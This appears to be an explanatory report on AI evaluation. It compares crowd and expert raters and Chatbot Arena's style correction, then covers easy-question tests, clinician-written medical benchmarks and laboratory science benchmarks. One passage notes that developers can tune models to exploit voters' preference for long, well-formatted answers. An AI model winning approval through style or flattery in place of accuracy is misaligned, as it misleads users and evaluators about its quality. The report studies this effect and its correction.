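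Evaluators with more experience do not always find more errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians' and a chatbot's advice about medicines, an expert, an advanced evaluator and a beginner read the same 70 chatbot answers. The expert found factual errors in 55.7% of them, the beginner in 45.7% and the advanced evaluator in 32.9%. They agreed much more closely about which answer was better, with all three preferring the physicians' answers in at least 97% of cases.

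### Style and length in Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena's voters give no reasons for their choices. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they may be unable to tell which answer is correct, but they can see which is longer and more neatly laid out. NLP News notes that formatting, style and even the type of humour can sway votes, and that developers can tune their models to take advantage of this.

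In August 2024 the organisers introduced a correction called style control. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula, alongside the two models' coefficients, for the difference in style between their answers:

P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m − βd))

Here d is the difference in a feature such as length, and β is the effect of that feature on votes. The organisers estimate β and the models' coefficients together from the votes. They included answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers, and βd is 0.3 in its favour. It will win 57% of the votes. The ordinary formula would rate that model higher, while the corrected formula accounts for the effect of length and gives both models the same coefficient.

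Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, some small models that gave long, heavily formatted answers, such as GPT-4o mini, dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The organisers later made the corrected ranking the default.

If thorough answers are both longer and better, the correction may remove some of the credit they deserve. It also adjusts only for features that a program can count, so charm and flattery can still win votes. And no adjustment for style can reveal factual errors that the voters missed.

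Replacing the voters with specialists would not fully solve this. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between pairs of medical answers and also rated each answer for harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities. Rankings based on their choices did not reliably match the safety of the answers. A persuasive, well-presented answer could beat a more cautious one, even though the same clinicians could identify harmful content when asked about it directly. Some of the weakness of Arena votes therefore comes from asking people, expert or not, for a single overall preference.

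### When many non-experts match an expert

The case for crowd labels goes back to an experiment in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). The researchers chose five language tasks that they expected untrained people to manage and that already had expert labels. They paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for ten independent labels on every item. All 21,690 labels cost about $26.

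| Task | Ten non-experts combined | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the emotions in news headlines | Correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for one expert |
| Rating how similar two words are | Correlation of 0.952 with the reference ratings | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed on 91% to 96% |
| Deciding which of two events came first | 94% correct | None for this version of the task |
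| Choosing the meaning of "president" | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best program |

For the headlines, individual non-experts were clearly worse than individual experts, but the average of four non-experts was as good as one expert. The number needed varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger and sadness, surprise took nine, and even ten were not enough for fear.

A vote among non-experts can expose a careless mistake in an expert's answer key. When workers labeled the meaning of "president", the crowd disagreed with the experts on only one sentence, which began with the Egyptian president saying he would visit Libya. The expert label for the word was "head of a company". Nine of the ten workers disagreed, and they were right. MMLU's answer key also contains mistakes.

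In Snow's inference task, workers judged existing pairs of sentences, and together they came close to expert agreement. Combining ten opinions on a label removes many individual mistakes. In SNLI, workers had to write the hypotheses themselves, and their shortcuts became clues to the correct labels. Averaging can't remove those shortcuts, because each hypothesis usually has only one writer.

Majority voting works when people make different mistakes. If nine people each have a 70% chance of labelling an item correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 27% of the time, which is worse than one person labelling alone.

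For ratings on a scale, a formula shows the limit:

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

In this formula, σ² is the variance of one person's error, n is the number of people, and ρ is the correlation between two people's errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0, and averaging over ten people reduces the variance to a tenth of σ². If ρ is 0.3, averaging over ten people reduces it only to 37% of σ², and adding more people can't bring it below 30%.

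When a question has more than two options, the result of a vote also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Outsiders answered 34% of GPQA's four-option questions correctly. If the wrong answers were spread evenly, each wrong option would get 22% of the votes, and a large enough group would choose the correct one. But if a tempting wrong option attracted 40%, it would win however many people voted. Good writers of hard multiple-choice questions try to include such an option.

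The failures described earlier look like shared errors. Even by majority vote, the lay readers in the study by Chi and colleagues missed 40% of the endorsements, probably because a warm tone misled many of them in the same way. Crowd raters of translations may share a preference for literal wording. In contrast, the workers who read about the Egyptian president all knew the word and had no common reason to get it wrong.

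Crowd workers also differ from other non-experts in how much care they take. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels from attentive non-experts with earlier expert labels in three studies. The non-experts disagreed with the experts no more than they disagreed with one another. The experts agreed with one another on 93% of the texts that language models labelled consistently, but on only 60% of those on which the models disagreed. When a text is ambiguous, a non-expert who disagrees with one expert may well agree with another. Some differences between crowds and experts may come from effort and attention, which an organiser can improve without hiring specialists.

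### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Expert-written tests usually concentrate on difficult work, so they can overlook failures on simple tasks. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of such tasks, with 544 text or image prompts in 20 categories such as arithmetic, counting and following formatting instructions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. In the other, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

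Kelly and colleagues began with popular social media posts in which users caught leading models making elementary mistakes. They sorted the mistakes by the skill involved and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain and easy for people to answer without special knowledge, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd.

The prompts come in 136 families of four, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. This allows three views of the same model:

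- On single attempts, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time.
- If one success in a family was enough, all five scored 100%.
- If every variant had to be right, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

These models could succeed in every family, but not every time. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴), even if its mistakes were random. The drop still matters for automating routine jobs. A program that reads thousands of invoices has to be right on nearly all of them, and 97% accuracy can leave many errors.

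The gap between the share of questions a model answered correctly at least once and the share it answered correctly every time was much wider for other models. Across all 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, it ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on image questions than on text questions.

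Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This excluded the many easy questions that models always answer correctly, so the scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Humanity's Last Exam also filtered questions by difficulty, but more strictly. The five models dated from before the summer of 2026, and newer models had no part in choosing the questions.

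Specialist knowledge would not have helped anyone write the question about coffee mugs, and the question would not have suited Humanity's Last Exam. However, the low consistency scores depend as much on the scoring rule as on the easy questions. An expert-written test could also include variants of each question and require a correct answer to all of them.

The public still helps find new failures. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that DeepMind is running a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. A large crowd suits this job well. Contestants don't have to agree with one another or represent all users, because one clear failure is useful and anyone can check the answer to an everyday question, such as one about coffee mugs.

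### What patients and users can judge

Users are also the best source for some judgments that no answer key contains. For example, only a patient can say whether an explanation was clear to them or answered the question that prompted their search.

In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. They found the physicians' answers too short (2.4) and the language model's slightly too long (3.4), on a scale where 1 was far too short, 3 was ideal and 5 was far too long. On the other scales, where 5 was best, the model scored higher than the physicians for completeness (4.5 to 3.4) and empathy (4.1 to 3.2), and the two were close for clarity (4.8 and 4.6).

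Patients know whether a text felt too short or whether they could follow it. They are less able to judge whether it is complete, because a patient who has never heard of a complication won't notice that the answer omits it.

In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, another group of patients compared ChatGPT's answers about X-rays and other radiation-based scans with text from hospital and other institutional websites. They rated ChatGPT 0.70 points higher on a seven-point scale covering satisfaction, comprehensibility, trust and reassurance. Their comments were mostly about clarity, and some complained that the websites were superficial. A radiologist checking both texts for errors might have missed that complaint.

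Long answers may also win votes partly because readers find the detail useful, not only because it looks impressive. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that patients often valued the extra detail in AI answers and considered it useful. The review concludes that AI help tends to make communication clearer if the information is accurate. Patients usually can't check the accuracy themselves.

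Physicians can misjudge what readers will understand. In the AskDocs comparison by Afolabi and colleagues, the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay readers to understand. The comparison used only 30 questions, so the pattern could be a coincidence. If it is real, a test that only physicians grade will favour answers that some patients can't use.

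## What do tests written by clinicians reveal that medical exam questions miss?

MedQA, the best-known medical test for language models, consists of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams for doctors in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. A typical American question describes a patient's age, symptoms, history and test results in a paragraph, then asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. To answer correctly, a person has to apply broad medical knowledge to the case.

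Leading models have scored above 90% on the American questions since late 2023, and other tests of medical knowledge have also become too easy. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) ran eight models of varying strength on eight medical benchmarks and counted a benchmark as saturated if the top three models all scored at least 85 out of 100. Three tests of medical knowledge met that definition.

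Doctors write both licensing exams and the newer clinician-written tests, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of expert authorship. The newer tests mostly require a written reply, and many also leave out information or deduct points for bad advice. Any of these differences could lower a model's score. The most useful studies keep the medical content the same and change only how the case is presented or answered.

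### Exam questions with parts removed or replaced

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested whether models need everything in an exam question to answer it. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA, that pair a short case description with a medical image, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions.

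The text alone may be enough for many of these questions. Gu and colleagues therefore picked out 175 NEJM questions that, according to clinicians, nobody could answer without the image. Each has five options, so guessing would score 20%. They then changed the options as well:

| Change to the options | GPT-5 without the image | GPT-5 with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Put in a new order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
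| All four wrong options replaced with ones from other questions | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Assuming it guessed the rest, GPT-5 could answer about 22% of the questions without seeing the images they depended on. This advantage disappeared when the wrong options came from other questions, so the original set of options must have contained a clue. The published questions may have been in the model's training data, allowing it to recognise the set. Exam writers also choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so the answer may be the option that has most in common with the others. Crowd workers left similar clues in SNLI, and writers with medical training seem to leave them too.

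When given the image, GPT-5 scored much higher if the wrong options were irrelevant. A multiple-choice score depends heavily on how tempting the wrong options are, and a doctor seeing a patient has no list of options.

### Misjudging urgency

Triage is the decision about how quickly a patient needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with examination or laboratory findings as well. The researchers then varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and whether relatives played down the symptoms. This made 16 variants of each version and 960 responses in all. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

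- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms.
- B: book an appointment for some time in the next few weeks.
- C: get seen in the next day or two.
- D: go straight to an emergency department.

Three physicians set the correct urgency levels. Where only one level was correct, ChatGPT Health chose it 35% of the time for level A, 93% for B, 77% for C and 48% for D, the emergency level. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

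The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. One asthma response mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but gave weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. In a separate check with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the model didn't underestimate the urgency in any of 128 responses. A model can do well on exam questions about textbook emergencies and still miss an emergency in its early stages.

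Although the test was about consumer advice, its instructions resembled those of an exam. The model had to answer with one letter, use only the information provided and ask no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in several formats. For some formats, they asked a language model to rewrite each vignette as a message from a patient without adding or removing facts. A physician checked all 60 rewrites, and the researchers replaced the eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

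| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers within the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, exam-style | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's message | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The last two rows have the same facts in the same words and differ only in the form of the answer, yet the measured rate of missed emergencies more than doubles. Two language models converted each free-text answer into a letter. All of the emergency answers they marked as too slow told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no letter for same-day care, so these answers counted as C. Also, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient was supposed to check or report, which a single-reply test can't follow up.

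Same-day care may still be too slow for someone whose inhaler has stopped working, so the models may have made real mistakes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. The answer key is also open to doubt, because a physician who reviewed 15 disputed answers chose a level outside the key's accepted range for nine of them.

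In a smaller experiment, the same researchers found the opposite effect. They ran each model 25 times in each format on a newly written asthma case. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 was right 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. The replication also has limits, because it didn't include ChatGPT Health and used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. ChatGPT Health had made one error on those variants of the four emergency vignettes.

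Other models also underestimate urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* evaluates 150 answers per model to patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated urgency in 4.7% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. The rates were higher for the 50 high-risk questions (8%, 16% and 22%), although 8% is only four answers.

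### Not asking for missing information

An exam question usually supplies every fact the candidate needs, but patients leave things out, often because they don't know what matters. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight, a good response is to ask for it. A multiple-choice exam can't give credit for asking unless that is one of the options.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, does give credit for it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built the test with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. OpenAI selected the 5,000 conversations for difficulty. Some are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make models fail. The tested model writes the next reply in each conversation. The physicians' rubrics for grading these replies contain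 48,562 different criteria.

The conversations cover seven themes:

- emergency referrals
- seeking missing context
- global health
- tasks with health data
- communication suited to the reader's expertise
- responding under uncertainty
- depth of the response

The criteria are also grouped by the quality they assess. The Decoder, an AI news site, lists the qualities as accuracy, completeness, communication quality, contextual understanding and instruction-following.

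HealthBench has already become much less useful for comparing models. In *InclusionMed*, the HealthBench scores of eight models, ranging from flagships to much weaker ones, had a standard deviation of 4 points or less. *InclusionMed* therefore replaced HealthBench in its index with HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor with 525 conversations between clinicians and a model.

On this newer test, the collaboration grouped the rubric criteria by what they assess and compared the ten leading models. The models did worst on gathering and clarifying information, earning a median of 66.1% of the available weight, compared with 79.7% for adapting to the patient's circumstances and resources. This weakness is less distinct in the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, which earned 74.2% on information gathering and 73.9% on completeness.

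A single reply can show whether a model asks a question, but not whether it uses the answer. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole online consultations. The model plays the doctor and starts with little more than the patient's opening message. Another model plays the patient from a script, based on a published case report or teaching case, and reveals many of the facts only when asked. It also raises worries of its own. The doctor model can order tests, make referrals and plan follow-up, and must write a clinical note at the end.

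To pass a case, a model must meet the standards for clinical decisions, consultation quality and use of the software tools. Among models from 12 families, the best passed 23.4% of the cases. Several models that were strong on clinical decisions often failed on tool use, so the best model's medical judgment was not necessarily wrong in the other 76.6%.

Models that asked more questions tended to make better clinical decisions, but they also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements. Zhu and colleagues point out that these models also wrote longer replies, which gave them more chances to say something false. Their data don't show that asking questions causes errors.

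### Leaving out a necessary action

A multiple-choice question includes the correct action among its options, so the candidate only has to recognise it, whereas a doctor writing a treatment plan has to think of it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured how often models fail to propose the correct action and how much harm could result.

The researchers selected 100 real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Eight language models then suggested good and bad actions for each case. A physician merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug at a particular dose.

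Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three had given the action that rating. The models wrote a free-text plan without seeing the list of actions, and a model grader matched the plan to the list.

Wu and colleagues mainly compared 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the systems' plans could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical search tools made the fewest errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

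In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion, with drugs beforehand to reduce the risk of another reaction. Its plan included a dangerous step and left out the referral.

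Some of the omissions may not reflect a lack of knowledge. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the task. General-purpose models also did better when the prompt encouraged a complete answer.

The researchers also wrote ten variants of each case with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on these variants. But the published analysis reports each model's worst score as the number of variants grows, and that score would tend to fall with more attempts even if the changes had no effect.

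The newest models also have trouble carrying out what they plan. In PhysicianBench, a model works in a simulated health record system, where it has to find information, place orders and write notes. According to *InclusionMed*, the ten leading models failed a median of 17.4% of the checks on actions and 12.8% of those on clinical reasoning.

### Adding unsupported statements

A written reply can contain the correct advice along with an invented finding or an unsafe suggestion, errors that a multiple-choice exam misses because the answer is only a letter.

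*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,620 consultations from JD Health, a large online health service in China, in which the patient had sent an image, such as a photograph or a laboratory report. The researchers cut off each consultation just before an important reply from the doctor and had 19 models write that reply. In the rubrics for scoring these replies, each criterion is worth between −20 and +20 points, with negative points for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice.

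Some leading models met at least as many positive criteria as the doctors, but they also triggered more negative ones and scored lower overall. A rubric with only positive criteria would have scored these models at least as high as the doctors.

The doctors had some advantages. A language model drafted each rubric from the case and the doctor's reply, although physicians then revised the draft and removed criteria that were too specific to that reply. The rubrics also limit length because JD Health requires its doctors to keep their messages short, and the doctors had written their replies under that rule.

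Models can also reach a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases from real hospital records. Clinicians developed 25 types of question for these cases, such as whether staff had followed a treatment protocol. Each system had to search the record, then answer "yes" or "no", or say that data were missing or the evidence was medically ambiguous.

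The systems gave the right answer in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. All of them erred more often by giving a definite answer when they should have deferred than by deferring when a definite answer was possible. Some right answers came from poor investigations, and scores fall by 4.8 to 14.8 points when only correct answers reached without a prohibited shortcut are counted. The reference answers came from several language models, and clinicians reviewed only a sample of them.

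Licensing questions rarely test this kind of restraint, because one option is always correct. Chatrath and colleagues cite earlier research in which models did substantially worse on medical multiple-choice questions when "none of the above" replaced a familiar option.

### Revising a judgment when the facts change

Doctors often have to change their minds as results come in. Medical educators test this skill with script concordance questions. The candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then learns one new fact and rates how much more or less likely the diagnosis has become, usually from −2 to +2. For example, the diagnosis might be a blood clot in the lung, and the new fact a normal result on a blood test for signs of clotting. Candidates get full credit for the rating most doctors on a panel chose, and partial credit for ratings fewer of them chose.

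*ER-Reason* (2025) adapts this method for language models. Emergency physicians wrote the questions from real emergency-room notes, with three to five possible diagnoses for each case. The questions reveal the facts in the order the doctors learned them, so each question builds on the one before. Most exam questions present all the facts at once, so they can't show whether a candidate is holding on to a first impression.

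Other studies have changed a fact and checked whether the answer changed with it. Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions that depended on them, so that a different option became correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The models may have learned to associate each question with its original answer, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

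Models also change their responses when given a new fact that shouldn't matter. In one of the scenarios written for Ramaswamy and colleagues, a 27-year-old reports thoughts of taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis support message in all 16 variants that described only the symptoms. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, the message didn't appear in any of the 16, although the patient was in just as much danger.

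In the image and laboratory experiments, the models were given each version of a case separately. The results show how a changed fact affects an answer, but they are only indirect evidence about whether a model would correct itself during a conversation.

### How physicians score on the same tests

Some models also outscore physicians on clinician-written tests. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI had physicians write replies to conversations in their specialty. They had unlimited time and could use the web, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*. The physicians scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot with medical search, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro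 was level with the physicians at 43.8, and Grok 4.2 was behind them at 36.1.

OpenAI built this test and used it to promote its own product, but the choice of conversations probably didn't raise the models' scores. In about a third of the conversations, doctors were looking for weaknesses in models, and OpenAI included 3.5 times as many of the hardest conversations as a random selection would have.

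Physicians' results on other tests depend a good deal on who they were and how they came to write their replies:

| Test | Who wrote the replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 for physicians, 36.1 to 59.0 for the models |
| ClinConsensus | Hospital physicians in China, many of them still in training | 34.0% for physicians, 39.6% to 52.1% for the models |
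| NOHARM | 101 American generalists answering questions meant for specialists | Physicians below the leading models |
| MedRealMM | The doctors who were treating the patients | Physicians above the models |

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why a physician's low score can be hard to interpret. It describes 2,500 Chinese cases, each with 30 equally weighted criteria. Physicians wrote replies to 285 of them, and other physicians found that the replies met about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. If qualified doctors cover only a third of a list that other doctors wrote, the list probably describes an unusually thorough reply.

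The models did better even though the researchers removed cases on which three earlier models averaged more than 50%. The comparison is rough, because physicians graded the physicians' replies and GPT-5.1 graded the models'. GPT-5.1 was the stricter of the two graders used for the models, so the models' lead may be larger than it looks.

A written reply shows what a physician chooses to type. Doctors don't normally write long, chatbot-style answers, as The Decoder notes about the original HealthBench. They may leave out what seems obvious or what they would discuss at the next appointment, and a rubric gives no points for what they leave out. The reply also doesn't show how well a doctor examines a patient, notices that someone looks ill or follows up when a treatment fails.

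However, physicians can also prefer a model's replies to those of other physicians. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) described a comparison in which one group of physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies from physicians and models, and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the physicians'. The panel also found fewer missed warning signs in the model's replies, and fewer failures to ask for needed context. But OpenAI was assessing its own model, and *Preferred, Not Safer* found that the answers clinicians prefer are not always the safest.

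The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study had almost the same instructions as the models, including the request for a complete plan. Each answered two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. They did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but not as well as leading models working alone. The physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. The cases were questions that primary care doctors had found hard enough to send to a specialist, so the study provides little evidence about routine care.

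### Scores of the newest models

The strongest recent models have moved further ahead of the physicians' score of 43.7 on HealthBench Professional. *InclusionMed* divides the conversations into five types of work, and GPT-6 Astra's lowest score for any type is 61.4. Since every conversation belongs to one type, the model's overall score must be at least 61.4. By the same reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 scored at least 58.4 overall and Gemini 4 Argon at least 53.8.

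The ten leading models had a median score of 59.1 for assessment and diagnosis and 53.0 for planning and carrying out treatment, and all ten did worse on treatment. A test made up mostly of diagnostic puzzles would therefore overstate their clinical ability.

The collaboration also sorts the conversations into six kinds of medical expertise. The models differ most on safety and ethics, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 21.0 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5. Communication with patients has the highest median, at 69.1, and medical calculation has the lowest, at 47.0. Both medians are uncertain because the five benchmarks in the index together contain only 32 tasks on patient communication and 34 on calculation.

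## What do tests written by scientists and other professionals reveal?

Outside medicine, people often judge a model's professional ability from generic benchmarks or from science quizzes such as GPQA, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 96%. Scientists, statisticians, lawyers and financial analysts have also written tests based on their own work. Models usually score lower on these, though not always. As in medicine, the format of the tests may explain part of the difference.

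### Published facts and laboratory practice

Textbooks and papers describe how an experiment should go but contain much less about how it goes wrong. A scientist whose experiment has failed might suspect an old reagent, a wrong temperature or a skipped step. Scientists usually learn which to check first from colleagues and earlier failures. This kind of skill, which people learn by practice and rarely write down, is called tacit knowledge.

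*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the original LAB-Bench (2024) as the first test of AI systems on practical biology research. LAB-Bench covers searching the literature, reading figures and tables, using databases, working with DNA sequences, planning experiments and troubleshooting protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment). Its successor, LABBench2, has 1,912 tasks on mostly the same skills.

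The troubleshooting questions come closest to testing tacit knowledge. Their writers have a PhD in biology or a related field, or are working towards one. A writer takes a protocol and introduces an error, such as a different incubation temperature, that would clearly ruin the result. The question describes the failed experiment, and the model has to name the one error that would explain it. If models aren't limited to one answer, they tend to suggest several changes, and a long enough list would probably include the right one.

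Many of the protocols are public, so a model might still recognise the original from memory and spot the altered step without understanding why the change matters. The writers could also submit their own protocols, some of them unpublished, which makes this less likely.

LAB-Bench used multiple-choice questions and gave models most of the material they needed. LABBench2 is closer to a working day:

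| Skill | LAB-Bench | LABBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a figure | Choose an answer, given an image of the figure | Write an answer, given the image, the whole paper or neither |
| Troubleshooting | Choose an answer about a protocol that contains an error | Write the answer, with longer and more complex protocols |
| Planning a DNA cloning experiment | Choose an answer about one part of the plan | Design the whole procedure, which a program checks by simulation |
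| Using databases | Find particular entries | Find more obscure entries in a larger number of databases |

All the models Laurent and colleagues compared scored lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench in every group of tasks the two tests share, by 26 to 46 percentage points. *K-Bench* (2026), another test of AI on scientific work, classes both as expert-authored, so expert authorship can't explain the drop. Laurent and colleagues attribute it to LABBench2's written answers and the need to find the right paper, file or database entry. Memorization may also have contributed, because LAB-Bench had been public since 2024 and many LABBench2 questions were new.

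Several models had come close to the maximum score on parts of LAB-Bench or had passed the human score, so someone who looked only at that benchmark would have thought that models had nearly mastered this work.

On the new test, models were good at reading a figure or table when given the image. They did worse when they had to find it in a full paper, and worse still when they had to find the paper first. Database questions were among the hardest, even for models that could search the web and run code.

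DNA sequences caused a different problem, because a single wrong letter can spoil the answer even when the operation is simple. Models did worst when they had to pick out or change a specific stretch of a longer sequence, and better when they had to describe the whole sequence. One overall score for sequence work would hide this difference.

Another part of LABBench2 tests scientific judgment. Laurent and colleagues took 100 systematic reviews, in which panels of experts had collected all the studies on a medical question and explained why they excluded some of them. The model gets the question and one excluded study, and has to work out why the panel excluded it. The answer key therefore consists of judgments that experts had already made in their own work, without a model test in mind.

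The amount of expert writing differs a lot between parts of the test. A biologist wrote templates for 20 types of sequence question, and a program turned each into 20 questions, producing 400 in total, or about a fifth of the test. Narrower tests, such as ChemBench for chemistry, cover a single subject in more depth.

The models in the LABBench2 comparison, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from around the end of 2025. Newer models still make many mistakes with scientific images. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test with 161 tasks, but it scored only 64%, even though the models had tools for inspecting the images.

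### Changes that scientists made to real protocols

Experts who invent tasks may overlook the constraints of real laboratory work, such as which reagents are in stock and which instruments are free. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its 149 tasks on differences between published protocols and the versions that scientists had already adapted on Benchling, a software platform for laboratory work.

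Each task gives the model the published protocol and a question phrased as a scientist would ask it. The rubric gives credit for what the scientist changed and for dealing with the effects on later steps. At least two reviewers, each with a PhD and at least three years' experience as a scientist, checked every task.

Averaged over ten attempts at each task, Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Counting only the best of the ten attempts would raise Claude's score to about 75%. This is an upper limit, because a scientist would have to recognise the best answer to benefit from it.

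GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were about equal on single attempts, but Kimi K3 was clearly ahead on the best of ten. Its answers varied more, with some weaker and others more complete. An experienced scientist who can compare several answers might do better with Kimi K3, while a beginner who takes the first answer would not benefit from the variation.

Sivakumar and colleagues looked informally at the failures and concluded that models are relatively good at reasoning from experimental evidence but weaker when a task depends on an expert's sense of the most likely cause or the best approach. This is what one would expect if models lack tacit knowledge.

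The rubrics may also lower models' scores, because each one is based on a change that a particular scientist made, and another scientist might have solved the problem differently. No scientists took the test, so nobody knows how well they would score. Sivakumar and colleagues also selected difficult tasks, and models may do better on the routine adjustments that make up most protocol work.

### Virology and the assessment of risk

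The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical laboratory knowledge in virology. Some of its questions involve images, and a subset is text only. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times each. Over that period, the top score on the text-only virology questions rose more than fourfold, and OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists.

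Several models also matched or passed experts on the biology questions in GPQA and on LAB-Bench's cloning questions, so the science quiz and the practical tests gave similar results in this case. The virology result is also evidence that models can acquire practical knowledge from text. Some of what scientists learn at the bench must be available in writing, or models must be able to work it out from what has been written.

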